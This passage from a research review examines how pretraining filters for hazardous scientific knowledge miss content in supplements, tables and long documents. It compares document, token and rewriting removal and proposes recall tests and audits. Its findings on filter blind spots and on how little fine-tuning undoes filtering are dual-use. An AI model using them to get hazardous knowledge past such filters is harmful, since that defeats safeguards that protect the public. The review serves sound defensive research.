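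None of these studies counted written procedures, which matter more to a hazard filter than lists of variants. Wei and colleagues mention that supplements often include experimental protocols, but gene and protein measurements make up nearly 60% of the table data by size. PDF and Word files, which probably contain most of the written methods, make up 53% of supplementary files but hold less than 3% of all supplementary text.

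### Whether supplements reach the training data

Hazardous content that appears only in a supplement does no harm if the developer never trains on supplements. *BIOMEDICA* (2025), a collection of biomedical articles with 66.5 billion tokens of text, takes its contents from the articles' main files and images, so it leaves out the accompanying spreadsheets and Word documents. The academic papers in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing set average about 370 tokens each, which is closer to the length of an abstract than to that of a complete paper, let alone one with supplements.

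Supplementary files are more likely to enter a corpus through crawled PDFs. FinePDFs draws on any PDF that Common Crawl has found, so it can include a supplement from a public website as a separate document, with no link to its paper. The supplement may have a heading like "Supplementary Table 4" but no title or abstract.

Developers who want more scientific text may add supplements deliberately. In a random sample of 10,000 articles, Wei and colleagues found almost 11 times as much data in the supplements as in the main texts. At that ratio, supplements for all the articles in BIOMEDICA would add very roughly 700 billion tokens, more than the 550 billion used to train each model in *Deep Ignorance*.

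Most of that would be long tables. The supplementary tables in the sample averaged about 284,000 bytes, compared with less than 1,000 for tables in the main text. At four characters per token, a table of 284,000 characters needs nine chunks of 8,192 tokens, and only the first chunk would have the headers unless the pipeline repeated them in the others.

### Adding context from the parent paper

Putting the paper's title and abstract in front of each chunk would give the classifier context for a supplement, and the result from Gobeill and colleagues suggests that they would often identify the right subject. A title and abstract totaling 250 tokens would fill 3% of an 8,192-token chunk but almost half of a 512-token one. However, the classifier might then base its score almost entirely on the abstract. It could flag every page of harmless measurements from a paper with an alarming title, and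 it could still miss a hazardous appendix if the paper's title is bland.

A simpler option is for the filter to drop a supplement whenever it drops the paper, so the classifier doesn't need to assess the supplement. However, each false alarm then removes more text. Among articles with supplements in Wei and colleagues' sample, the supplements averaged about 1.2 million bytes, 29 times the size of an average main text. Much of the lost text would be measurements, so losing it may harm the language model less than its size suggests.

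Linking in that direction can't catch a hazardous supplement to a harmless paper, so the filter still has to score supplements separately. It could start with PDF and Word files, which would add only about 30% to the text it has to process if they make up the same share of the data in the whole archive as in the sample.

Both methods require matching supplements to their papers. This is easy in PubMed Central, and *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* describes a pipeline that links each supplement to its article by the article's identifier. A PDF from a general crawl may have no identifier, so a developer would have to match it by web address or wording. These uses of the parent paper are plausible but untested in hazard filters.

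### Separate thresholds and training examples

A separate threshold for each format can help if the format lowers all scores equally. Suppose again that raw scores follow normal curves of equal width, and that the threshold for prose catches 95% of hazardous chunks and flags 0.5% of benign ones. The table shows what happens if hazardous tables score two standard deviations lower than hazardous prose.

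| Benign tables | Threshold | Recall on hazardous tables | Benign tables flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also score two standard deviations lower | Same as prose | 36% | Under 0.001% |
| Also score two standard deviations lower | Lowered for tables | 95% | 0.5% |
| Score the same as benign prose | Same as prose | 36% | 0.5% |
| Score the same as benign prose | Lowered for tables | 95% | 28% |

If benign tables also score lower, lowering the threshold restores the original performance. If they don't, the classifier no longer separates hazardous tables from benign ones well, and the lower threshold removes more than a quarter of the benign tables.

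Quality filters provide the nearest test of separate thresholds for different kinds of page. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then selected the best pages within each combination of topic and format, which in effect gave each combination its own threshold. Models trained on this selection averaged 56.2% on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.2% for models trained on pages chosen with a single threshold. Part of the gain came from choosing a better mixture of topics and formats, so the result doesn't show how much separate thresholds would help a hazard filter.

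Developers could set a different filter threshold for each format without building a new classifier, since *Essential-Web v1.0* already has document-type labels for 24 trillion tokens. But those labels describe whole documents, so a table inside a long report would get the threshold for reports. A hazard filter would work better if it detected the format of each chunk.

When hazardous and benign tables get similar scores, the classifier needs training examples in that format. HateBERT's large gain in recall after training on web pages suggests that suitable examples can help a lot, although not all of it came from the new format. Developers could extend O'Brien and colleagues' method by having a language model turn labeled papers into tables, notes and lists. They would need to convert hazardous and harmless papers in equal proportions. They would also need people to check a sample, as Eiras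 and colleagues did, because a rewrite that loses the hazardous detail should no longer be labeled hazardous.

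## Removing documents, passages or tokens

A filter that finds the hazardous page in the sample report can remove the whole report or only part of it. The unit a filter removes can differ from the unit it scores. O'Brien and colleagues scored chunks and dropped whole documents, but they could have used the same scores to remove only the flagged chunks. A classifier that scores every token makes it possible to remove a single phrase.

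| Unit removed from the sample report | Tokens removed | Harmless tokens lost | Hazardous share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 40,000 | 39,400 | 1.5% |
| One chunk of 8,192 | 8,192 | 7,592 | 7.3% |
| One chunk of 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,448 | 29.3% |
| Two chunks of 512 | 1,024 | 424 | 58.6% |
| Hazardous tokens only | 600 | 0 | 100% |

Removing smaller units keeps more harmless text, but classifier errors are more likely to leave hazardous text in the training data. For example, splitting a report into 512-token chunks could divide a hazardous passage into two fragments, the smaller one 136 tokens long. If the classifier flags only the larger fragment, those 136 tokens stay in the training data. Dropping the whole report would have removed both fragments.

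### Five ways to remove text

Document removal discards the whole document. Passage deletion cuts out the flagged passage and joins the text on either side. Rewriting uses a language model to produce a new version without the flagged content.

Token masking and token replacement change how the model trains. Normally, the model reads the tokens x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ and gives a probability to the next one, xᵢ. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly it predicts:

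loss = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In ordinary training, every mᵢ is 1. Masking sets mᵢ to 0 for hazardous tokens, so they stay in the model's input but the model is not trained to predict them. Replacement also sets mᵢ to 0, and it swaps each hazardous token for a placeholder so that the original token is not in the input.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
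| Document removal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Passage deletion | The remaining text, joined up | All of the remaining text |
| Token masking | The full text | Everything except the hazardous tokens |
| Token replacement | The remaining text and placeholders | Everything except the placeholders |
| Rewriting | The new version | All of the new version |

Masking keeps the text coherent, but some knowledge can leak through. Suppose a filter masks the amount in "Give each fern 300 ml, so a three-litre can is enough for ten." The model isn't trained to produce "300 ml", but learning to use that amount helps it predict "ten". *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) uses this effect deliberately. Its models learned to recognize toxic text without becoming more likely to write it. That is useful for toxicity, but a developer trying to keep certain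 knowledge out of a model would not want it to understand the masked text.

Developers already remove text in different units for different problems. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering sexual and similar content out of the corpus, but scrubbing sensitive personal details from text that stays in it.

### Labeling single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the most detailed comparison of document and token filtering. They could not train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they used medicine as a proxy domain and tried to preserve neighbouring knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

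To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford first needed examples of medical tokens. They got these using an existing sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features respond to a recognizable subject. Rathi and Radford had one language model describe each feature and another decide which descriptions were medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.

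They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their mean). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, repeating this until no more tokens qualified. This was meant to capture all of "insert the catheter", for example, not just "catheter".

Running Gemma on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" help show whether it means a disease or a computer program. On web documents, this classifier had an F1 of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one based on ModernBERT, a general-purpose model of similar size. A document classifier built on the same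 two models reached 0.941, but the token and document scores measure different tasks, so the higher score doesn't mean that document filtering works better.

The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of their tokens were medical according to the autoencoder labels, so dropping those documents would discard about one harmless token for every medical one. The token classifier also flagged tokens as medical in other documents, and only 23% of all documents had none. Some of these flags must be false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tokens at random, over 99% of harmless 500-token documents would contain at least one false alarm. The share of documents that were over 10% medical is more informative. It was 37%, about twice the share that the document classifier flagged.

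### What token filtering did to the models

Rathi and Radford first varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on what was left. Whenever the two kinds of filter made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text.

They then measured the slowdown from each filter by comparing the computation used to train the filtered model with the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token replacement and about 30-fold with document filtering. Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a model with 1.8 billion parameters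 about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million, and a 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series is larger than that, so the 7,000 figure appears to rest on extrapolation.

Loss on medical text also favours masking, because masking acts directly on the predictions that loss measures. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models with questions too. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On open questions about health, token filtering made answers 10 to 20 times less correct, while document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token replacement described a cold as "a lack of heat". Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

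The difference between masking and replacement was clearest when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, as someone with access to the weights might. To match the unfiltered model, models trained with masking needed twice as much text as those trained with document filtering, and models trained with replacement needed almost nine times as much. This fits the concern that models learn from masked text when it remains in their context.

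Filtering can also affect how well a model learns which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token replacement refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering helps because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, token-filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

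### Training a token classifier on document labels

Real hazards may lack suitable autoencoder features, and most existing labels apply to documents rather than tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore had a language model label documents or sentences, gave each token the label of the text containing it, and trained new token classifiers on these labels. The new classifiers were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens than one trained on token labels. Models trained on text filtered by the new classifiers also performed close to the original results, although the gap widened with model size.

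This method suits a developer with a collection of labeled papers because it is simpler than multiple-instance learning. It works because the errors in the labels tend to cancel out. The classifier learns to give little weight to a word like "however", which appears about equally often in medical and other documents, and more weight to "catheter", which appears mostly in medical ones.

The method should work less well on documents like the sample report, where 98.5% of the labels would be wrong if every token inherited the report's label. Most medical papers are medical on nearly every page, so the experiment did not test this case. A developer could avoid the problem by taking hazardous examples from short documents or from passages someone has already picked out.

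### Document filters set for high recall

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine and FineWeb-Edu but set their document filter to miss as little as possible. The filter removed the highest-scoring documents until the removed documents made up 20% of all tokens. On test documents, this caught 99% of medical documents with a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the documents removed were not medical. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus.

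The 99% recall applies only to documents about medicine, because the model that labeled the test documents was instructed to judge each one by its subject. A history book with one page of medical advice counts as non-medical, so the filter could miss every such page and still have a measured recall of 99%. The classifier also averages the vectors of a document's chunks, which would dilute the signal from that page.

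Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned their models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. They included a version of Rathi and Radford's token replacement and their own method, suppression. Suppression starts with the document filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

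| Parameters | Document filter | Token replacement | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 (1.26 times) | 390,000 (3.05 times) |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 (1.51 times) | 470,000 (4.07 times) |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 180,000 (1.50 times) | 1,580,000 (13.53 times) |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 tokens | 230,000 (2.16 times) | 2,090,000 (20.36 times) |

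Token replacement again beat document filtering, but by a factor of at most 2.16, far less than the almost ninefold gap in the earlier study. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford set their document filter at the threshold with the best F1, which lets more medical documents through. Their largest model was also nearly twice the size, and the two studies used different training algorithms. At the model sizes Glarou and Jaggi tested, all of these safeguards took little data to undo, since even two million tokens is only about 50 times the length of the sample report.

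Token replacement also did more harm to biology in this comparison. At the largest size, it raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for the document filter. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering does less harm to biology, because they compared filters that were equally effective against medicine. Glarou and Jaggi chose how many tokens to replace by matching the general performance of their suppression method, and the resulting token filter was considerably more effective against medicine than the document filter.

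Glarou and Jaggi found that suppressing only the medical tokens in each document did slightly less damage to biology than suppressing whole documents, but was easier to undo. In the smallest model, undoing token suppression took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, compared with 3.05 times for whole-document suppression. They think errors in the token labels may be partly responsible. Whole removed documents can therefore be useful for suppression, even if a developer prefers to filter by token.

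### Which tokens a model learns from

Topic classifiers flag tokens related to a subject, but a model may learn most from only some of them. Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data changed a model's behaviour. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to single tokens, using a biosecurity benchmark as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Researchers took a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the papers selected by the benchmark's developers. They then traced the model's benchmark performance back through every training step to score how much each token had helped or hurt it. To check the scores, they trained the model again without the 10% of tokens that had helped most. Its loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062, 21 times the 0.003 rise when they removed a random 10%.

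The useful information is therefore quite concentrated, even in text chosen for its relevance. A filter that removed only the most influential tokens could in principle leave most of a paper intact. But Quirke and colleagues compared their selection only with random tokens, so the result doesn't show that attribution is better than a topic classifier. They also selected tokens for their effect on one benchmark, so other tokens might matter more for questions outside it.

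Attribution also takes a lot of compute, because it requires first training a model on the hazardous text, and the accurate method has to track the whole training run. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, that method's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the results of actual retraining, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 for three methods that use less compute. A developer could run attribution on a small sample and train an ordinary classifier to predict the scores, much as Rathi and Radford did with autoencoder labels.

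### Rewriting

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rated web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the text that scored 1 to 3. The rewrites explain why the material is sensitive and present it in forms such as a lesson or a conversation. In one, a parent explains a photograph of a lynching to a child. Text rated 4 or 5 became the basis for essays on ethics and for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

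The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Before this test, every model went through safety training and then further training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
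| Text rated 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that removing all harmful text made the model less safe because it never learned how to respond to such text. That may be right for insults or incitement, where the aim is to change how the model behaves. But a hazard filter aims to keep certain knowledge out of the model, and their test does not measure knowledge. A model could comply with 43.8% of requests for technical help without giving any useful information.

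The rewrites are also designed to preserve facts. If a document still gives the quantities and steps of a hazardous method, a warning at the top does not stop the model from learning them. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) likewise rewrites toxic text to keep its information available for training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a related approach that leaves selected documents in place and adds written reflections to them. For hazardous knowledge, a rewriter would have to delete the details and keep only a general description, and the filter would have to score the new text before training.

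Rewriting is also slow and can introduce errors. *SELECting over Tokens* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to clean web pages. Labeling each token as worth keeping or not took 11 milliseconds per sample, while having a smaller language model write editing instructions took 28. Writing out a full new version would normally take longer still. Tong and colleagues also warn that generated text can contain invented facts that are hard to check, which a method that only deletes text cannot introduce.

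### The case for dropping whole documents

The difference in computation between removing documents and removing tokens can be small, although document removal is often thought to need much less. A transformer needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on one. The two networks in Rathi and Radford's token classifier have 448 million parameters in total, so reading a corpus with them takes about 8% as much computation as training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figure is 0.2%. Their document classifier used the same networks, so running it took about as much computation. Document filtering takes less when a simple first stage such as a blocklist clears most documents, but a token filter could use the same first stage if it were acceptable to miss hazardous content in documents without listed terms.

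Rathi and Radford found that token masking was roughly ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so filtering only the later part of training is a poor way to save effort.

Document filtering removes more unrelated text when the target topic is common. Medicine is so widespread in FineWeb-Edu that filtering it out by document removes a lot of other material. Real hazards are rarer, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped more than 8% of their main corpus with little effect on most benchmarks. Losing long technical documents could still matter to a developer who is short of scientific text.

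Evidence from quality filtering suggests that removing text in smaller units preserves more useful text. Tong and colleagues kept 59.6% of raw web text by deleting tokens, while the best set of document rules kept 51.0%. Models trained on equal amounts of text averaged 45.3% on ten benchmarks with the token filter and 44.1% with the document rules. A filter that removed whole lines, set to keep as much text as the token filter, reached 44.5%. These differences are small and come from single training runs. They also may not carry over to hazard filtering, because advertising and menus are easier to cut out of a page than a hazardous method is.

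Simplicity is a better argument for document removal. Removing whole documents works with any training software, and people can check the results by reading what was dropped. Masking and replacement require the pipeline to carry a label for every token through to training. If the classifier and the language model split text into different tokens, the labels also have to be converted. Rathi and Radford did this for their training labels, marking each new token as medical if any part of it had been labeled medical.

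Token classifiers can also leave text in fragments. Tong and colleagues found that theirs sometimes misjudged a few tokens in the middle of a good passage. They reduced these errors by also training it to predict which label should follow which. Token F1 hardly changed, from 93.2 to 93.3, but F1 for getting whole passages exactly right rose from 37.5 to 49.5. A hazard filter with a token F1 of 93 could leave pieces of many hazardous passages behind, so a developer should measure how many passages it removes completely.

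Document removal helps with joint hazards only if the filter flags something in the document. In the hospital handbook described earlier, neither the page that names the medicine nor the page with the schedule scores high, so the filter removes nothing, whether it works on documents, passages or tokens. But if a document contains one obvious hazard, removing the whole document also removes related details that look harmless on their own, such as a table without headers.

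Removing a whole document also removes hazardous passages that the classifier misses, as long as it catches another passage in the same document. If a document has three hazardous passages and the classifier catches each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, then removing passages leaves 20% of the hazardous text on average, while removing documents leaves 0.8%. In practice, misses tend to cluster, so the advantage is smaller, but it is probably still large for documents that are hazardous throughout.

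A model might also infer the content of a removed passage from the text around it. In *Connecting the Dots*, models identified cities from scattered distances, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter. The evidence so far is mostly against this concern. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token replacement suppressed medical knowledge far better than document removal, even though it leaves all the surrounding text in place. However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might fill in gaps that a small one cannot. The concern is harder to answer for masking, which leaves the hazardous text itself in the model's input.

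The choice can depend on how much of a document is hazardous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. Dropping a whole document is easiest to justify when it is devoted to a hazardous area. If a long document has a single flagged passage, a filter could remove the passage and a margin around it. A margin of 200 tokens on each side would remove 1,000 tokens from the sample report instead of 40,000, and would catch both fragments of the passage even if the classifier had flagged only the larger one. Neither Rathi and Radford nor Glarou and Jaggi tested such a combination.

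## Measuring what a filter misses

Developers need to know how much hazardous text a filter leaves in the corpus. Those who measure this usually report a single recall figure, which can be high even if the filter misses most of the hazardous text in one class of documents.

### How one recall figure hides a blind spot

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 documents, each with one hazardous passage.

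| Test documents | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 950 | 930 | 97.9% |
| Long | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 50 long documents make up 5% of the test set but account for 30 of the 50 misses, so the filter's recall on long documents is 40%. If 30% of the hazardous documents in the real corpus are long, the filter's recall there is 80.5%. If the test set contains only short, clean prose, measured recall is 97.9% and the developer gets no warning of the problem. Fifty long documents are still too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 28% to 54%.

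*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives a real example from a different task, detecting instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system. Recall was 99.88% on synthetic records and 86.20% on original ones, or 94.77% overall. The false-positive rate was 3.21% on benign records inside an added wrapper and 19.90% on original benign records. Overall recall and the overall false-positive rate therefore depended on the mix of records in the test set.

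Breaking results down by length takes little extra work if the test set already includes long documents. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a detector for harmful chatbot responses, sorts the responses into five equal groups by length and gives recall and false-positive rates for each. The detector had higher recall than a rival in 24 of 30 comparisons and tied in two. On one of the two datasets, it had lower recall than the rival only on the longest responses from one chatbot. *TRACE* also warns that an overall false-positive rate can hide how many of the false alarms are in long responses.

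Some common measures, such as AUROC, don't depend on a threshold, so they can hide even more misses. The document classifier in *DETER* has an AUROC of 0.98, which means that a random medical document outscores a random non-medical one 98% of the time. Yet its recall was 51% at the strict threshold Glarou and Jaggi used to choose documents for suppression, and 99% at the much looser threshold of their document filter. Developers need to measure recall at the threshold the filter will use.

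### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated some with language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge.

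Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harm, had the highest F1 at 0.96, but a much smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples reached 0.94. The tests also included fastText and a method that compares how well two models predict a document, one of them specialized in harmful text. If the specialized model predicts the document much better than the other model does, the document is probably harmful.

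Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. They then tested adding the prompted classifier as a second step, and adding their list of weapons-related names to flag documents in parallel. They trained models on the output of each filter at several thresholds, replacing removed documents with others from a larger pool so that every model saw the same number of examples. Neither addition reliably helped, and the prompted classifier slightly raised scores on harmful questions, so they used the small model alone.

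Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents differ from real ones, and length may be part of the difference. An answer to a question is usually short and on one subject, while a web page or report can be long and cover many. But they did not test length separately, so the experiment doesn't show that it contributed.

Other explanations are plausible. Telling answers about weapons from answers to general biology questions is easier than telling hazardous virology from harmless virology. Different versions of the model wrote the two sets of answers, so differences in style may also have helped the classifiers tell them apart. If the second step only rechecked documents that the first had flagged, it could return hazardous documents to the corpus but never catch one that the first had missed. The rise was also small, so chance may explain some of it.

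A developer could test the effect of length by inserting the same synthetic answers into harmless documents of different lengths and rerunning both classifiers. If the prompted classifier lost its advantage as the documents got longer, length would be part of the explanation.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a filter that selects factual documents. Two classifiers, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, had similar test scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

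### Planting harmless passages

In a planted-passage test, the tester inserts known passages into documents, runs the documents through the whole pipeline and counts how many of the passages the filter catches. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025), a version of the harmful-sentence study described earlier, is a good model for the design because it varied each factor independently.

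The test doesn't need any hazardous text. A tester can replace the hazard classifier with one trained on a proxy domain, such as houseplant care, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. This measures the effects of extraction, truncation, chunking and aggregation, but not the hazard classifier's weaknesses. To test those, the tester can plant harmless passages that the real classifier wrongly flags when it processes them alone.

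A full test could combine these settings:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Document length | 1,000, 8,000, 40,000 and 128,000 tokens |
| Position of the passage | Beginning, middle and end |
| Format of the passage | Prose, table, footnote, code and supplementary file |
| Stage at which the tester plants it | In the source file before extraction, and in the extracted text |

This makes 120 combinations, or cells. At 100 passages per cell, the pipeline has to process 12,000 documents totaling about 530 million tokens, roughly 0.1% of the main corpus in *Deep Ignorance*. The same 100 passages should appear in every cell, so that differences between cells come from the settings. The tester has to run the cells separately, because deduplication might otherwise delete the repeated passages.

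Two control groups make the results easier to interpret. The first is the passages alone, as clean text, which gives the classifier's best recall. The second is the host documents without the passages. If the filter drops 10% of those, a recall of 10% in some cell means it isn't detecting the passages. Suitable hosts can be hard to find if the proxy is a common subject, such as medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

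A tester who plants passages before extraction also has to check whether each one reached the training text, and exclude those that did not from the recall figure.

The pattern across cells helps to identify the cause of a blind spot:

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Recall drops to almost nothing beyond a fixed position | Truncation |
| Recall falls gradually as more text surrounds the passage | Dilution |
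| Recall changes when the passage moves by a few hundred tokens | Chunk boundaries |
| Recall is lower for tables than for prose at every length | Format |
| Recall is lower for passages planted before extraction | Extraction errors |

With 100 passages per cell, each recall figure is accurate to within about ten points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 95% to 40%, but not always one from 95% to 90%. With 120 cells, a few will look unusual by chance, so the tester should repeat those with new passages. The tester should then report recall for every cell, because averaging all 120 would again hide the cells with low recall.

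Planted passages may not fit their surroundings, which could make them easier or harder to detect than real ones. They also test only the layouts that the tester thought of. Tracing real documents avoids the first problem. *Essential-Web v1.0* took 30 web programming sites and 42 mathematics sites that people had checked by hand, and measured how many of their pages each classifier found in a crawl of 104 million documents. A simple fastText classifier found only 25.2% of the programming pages. For mathematics, it could reach 98.5% recall, but only by selecting nearly half the crawl.

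Tracing can also show where documents disappear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a search for useful factual pages in the developers' own corpus: 41% had never been in the raw data, 24% had been there but were discarded by the pipeline, and 35% remained. A hazard filter's developer could trace known documents on a proxy subject in the same way, hoping to find that the filter had discarded nearly all of those in the raw data.

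### Auditing the text that a filter keeps

An audit of kept text can find misses that nobody thought to test for. If auditors read n random documents from the kept text and find no hazards, the 95% upper limit on the share of hazardous documents is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For 3,000 documents, the limit is about 0.1%. In a corpus of 400 million documents, about the size of the main corpus in *Deep Ignorance*, that would mean up to 400,000 misses. The filter's recall could then be as low as 71% if it had correctly removed a million hazardous documents, or 20% if it had correctly removed 100,000.

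Reading more documents lowers the limit on misses only slowly. At 250 words a minute, 3,000 web pages of average length take about 180 hours to read. Lowering the limit to 400 misses would require reading 3 million pages, or about 90 years of full-time work.

A random sample also contains few of the documents most likely to contain hazardous content the filter missed. Suppose 1% of the 400 million kept documents are long. The table gives the upper limit on misses in each group if auditors read 3,000 documents and find no misses.

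| Kept documents | Random sample | Upper limit on misses | Sample split evenly | Upper limit on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million long | 30 | 380,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| 396 million others | 2,970 | 399,000 | 1,500 | 790,000 |

Splitting the sample evenly lowers the limit for long documents by a factor of almost 50 but doubles it for the others. The split doesn't lower the limit for the whole corpus, but it is still worthwhile if planted-passage tests have shown that the filter works well on short documents, because the main uncertainty is then about the long ones. The same method works for tables, scanned PDFs or any other format that the developer can label.

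Sampling by score also helps, because auditors find more misses when they read more of the documents that scored just below the threshold. Suppose there are another 4 million of these borderline documents and 2% of them, or 80,000, are hazardous. A random sample of 3,000 documents would include about 30 borderline ones, and more than half the time none of the 30 would be hazardous. If auditors read 1,500 borderline documents instead, they would find about 30 misses and could estimate the total at 80,000, give or take 28,000.

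Checking documents with borderline scores is a poor way to find content that a filter fails to see. If a filter truncates a report before its hazardous page, the report scores like a harmless document, far from the threshold. Developers therefore need to sample documents by length and format as well as by score.

A larger model can extend the audit to many more documents. Suppose it reads 3 million kept documents and flags 80% of the hazardous ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. People then read about 3,000 flagged documents, as many as before. If they find no hazards, the upper limit for the whole corpus falls from 400,000 misses to 500. This limit is valid only if the 80% rate applies to the kinds of document that the first filter misses. If the larger model reads the same truncated or garbled text, it will miss the same passages.

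Running a second filter over the first one's output can also help show what the first missed, without human readers. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) checked whether filters for text quality removed sentences that toxicity filters had flagged. One quality filter kept 85% of all sentences and 93.5% of the flagged ones. Another kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences were more likely than average to pass each quality filter, so a developer shouldn't count on a quality filter to catch what a safety filter misses.

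A full-text search covers every document, whatever its length. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) built a search index of training data for the open model Apertus and counted documents that contained terms from several lists, including one of chemical warfare substances. These counts have no sampling error, but they don't measure what a filter missed, because a harmless document, such as a history of the First World War, can name the same substances. Auditors can use the counts to decide where to look first.

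All of these estimates assume that auditors recognize a hazard when they read it. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two people judged whether each of 500 sentences should be removed, and they agreed on 85%. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automated filters disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. If auditors recognize only 80% of hazards, the 400,000 in the first example becomes 500,000. Long documents are especially hard to audit because reading 1,500 documents the length of the sample report would take about 3,000 hours, and a tired reader could easily miss one page in eighty.

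### What developers disclose

The largest developers publish almost no data on what their filters miss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, but does not report their recall, how much data they removed, or any audit. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

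Newer documents are no more specific about filter errors:

| Document | What it discloses about filtering | Recall or audit of kept text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) | A data processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information | None |
| OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) | Keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files, to remove illegal content | None |
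| Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5 | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking, to remove illegal content | None |

The two public summaries follow the same template, which calls only for a general description of how the developer removes illegal content. Much hazardous science is legal to publish, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning a hazard filter.

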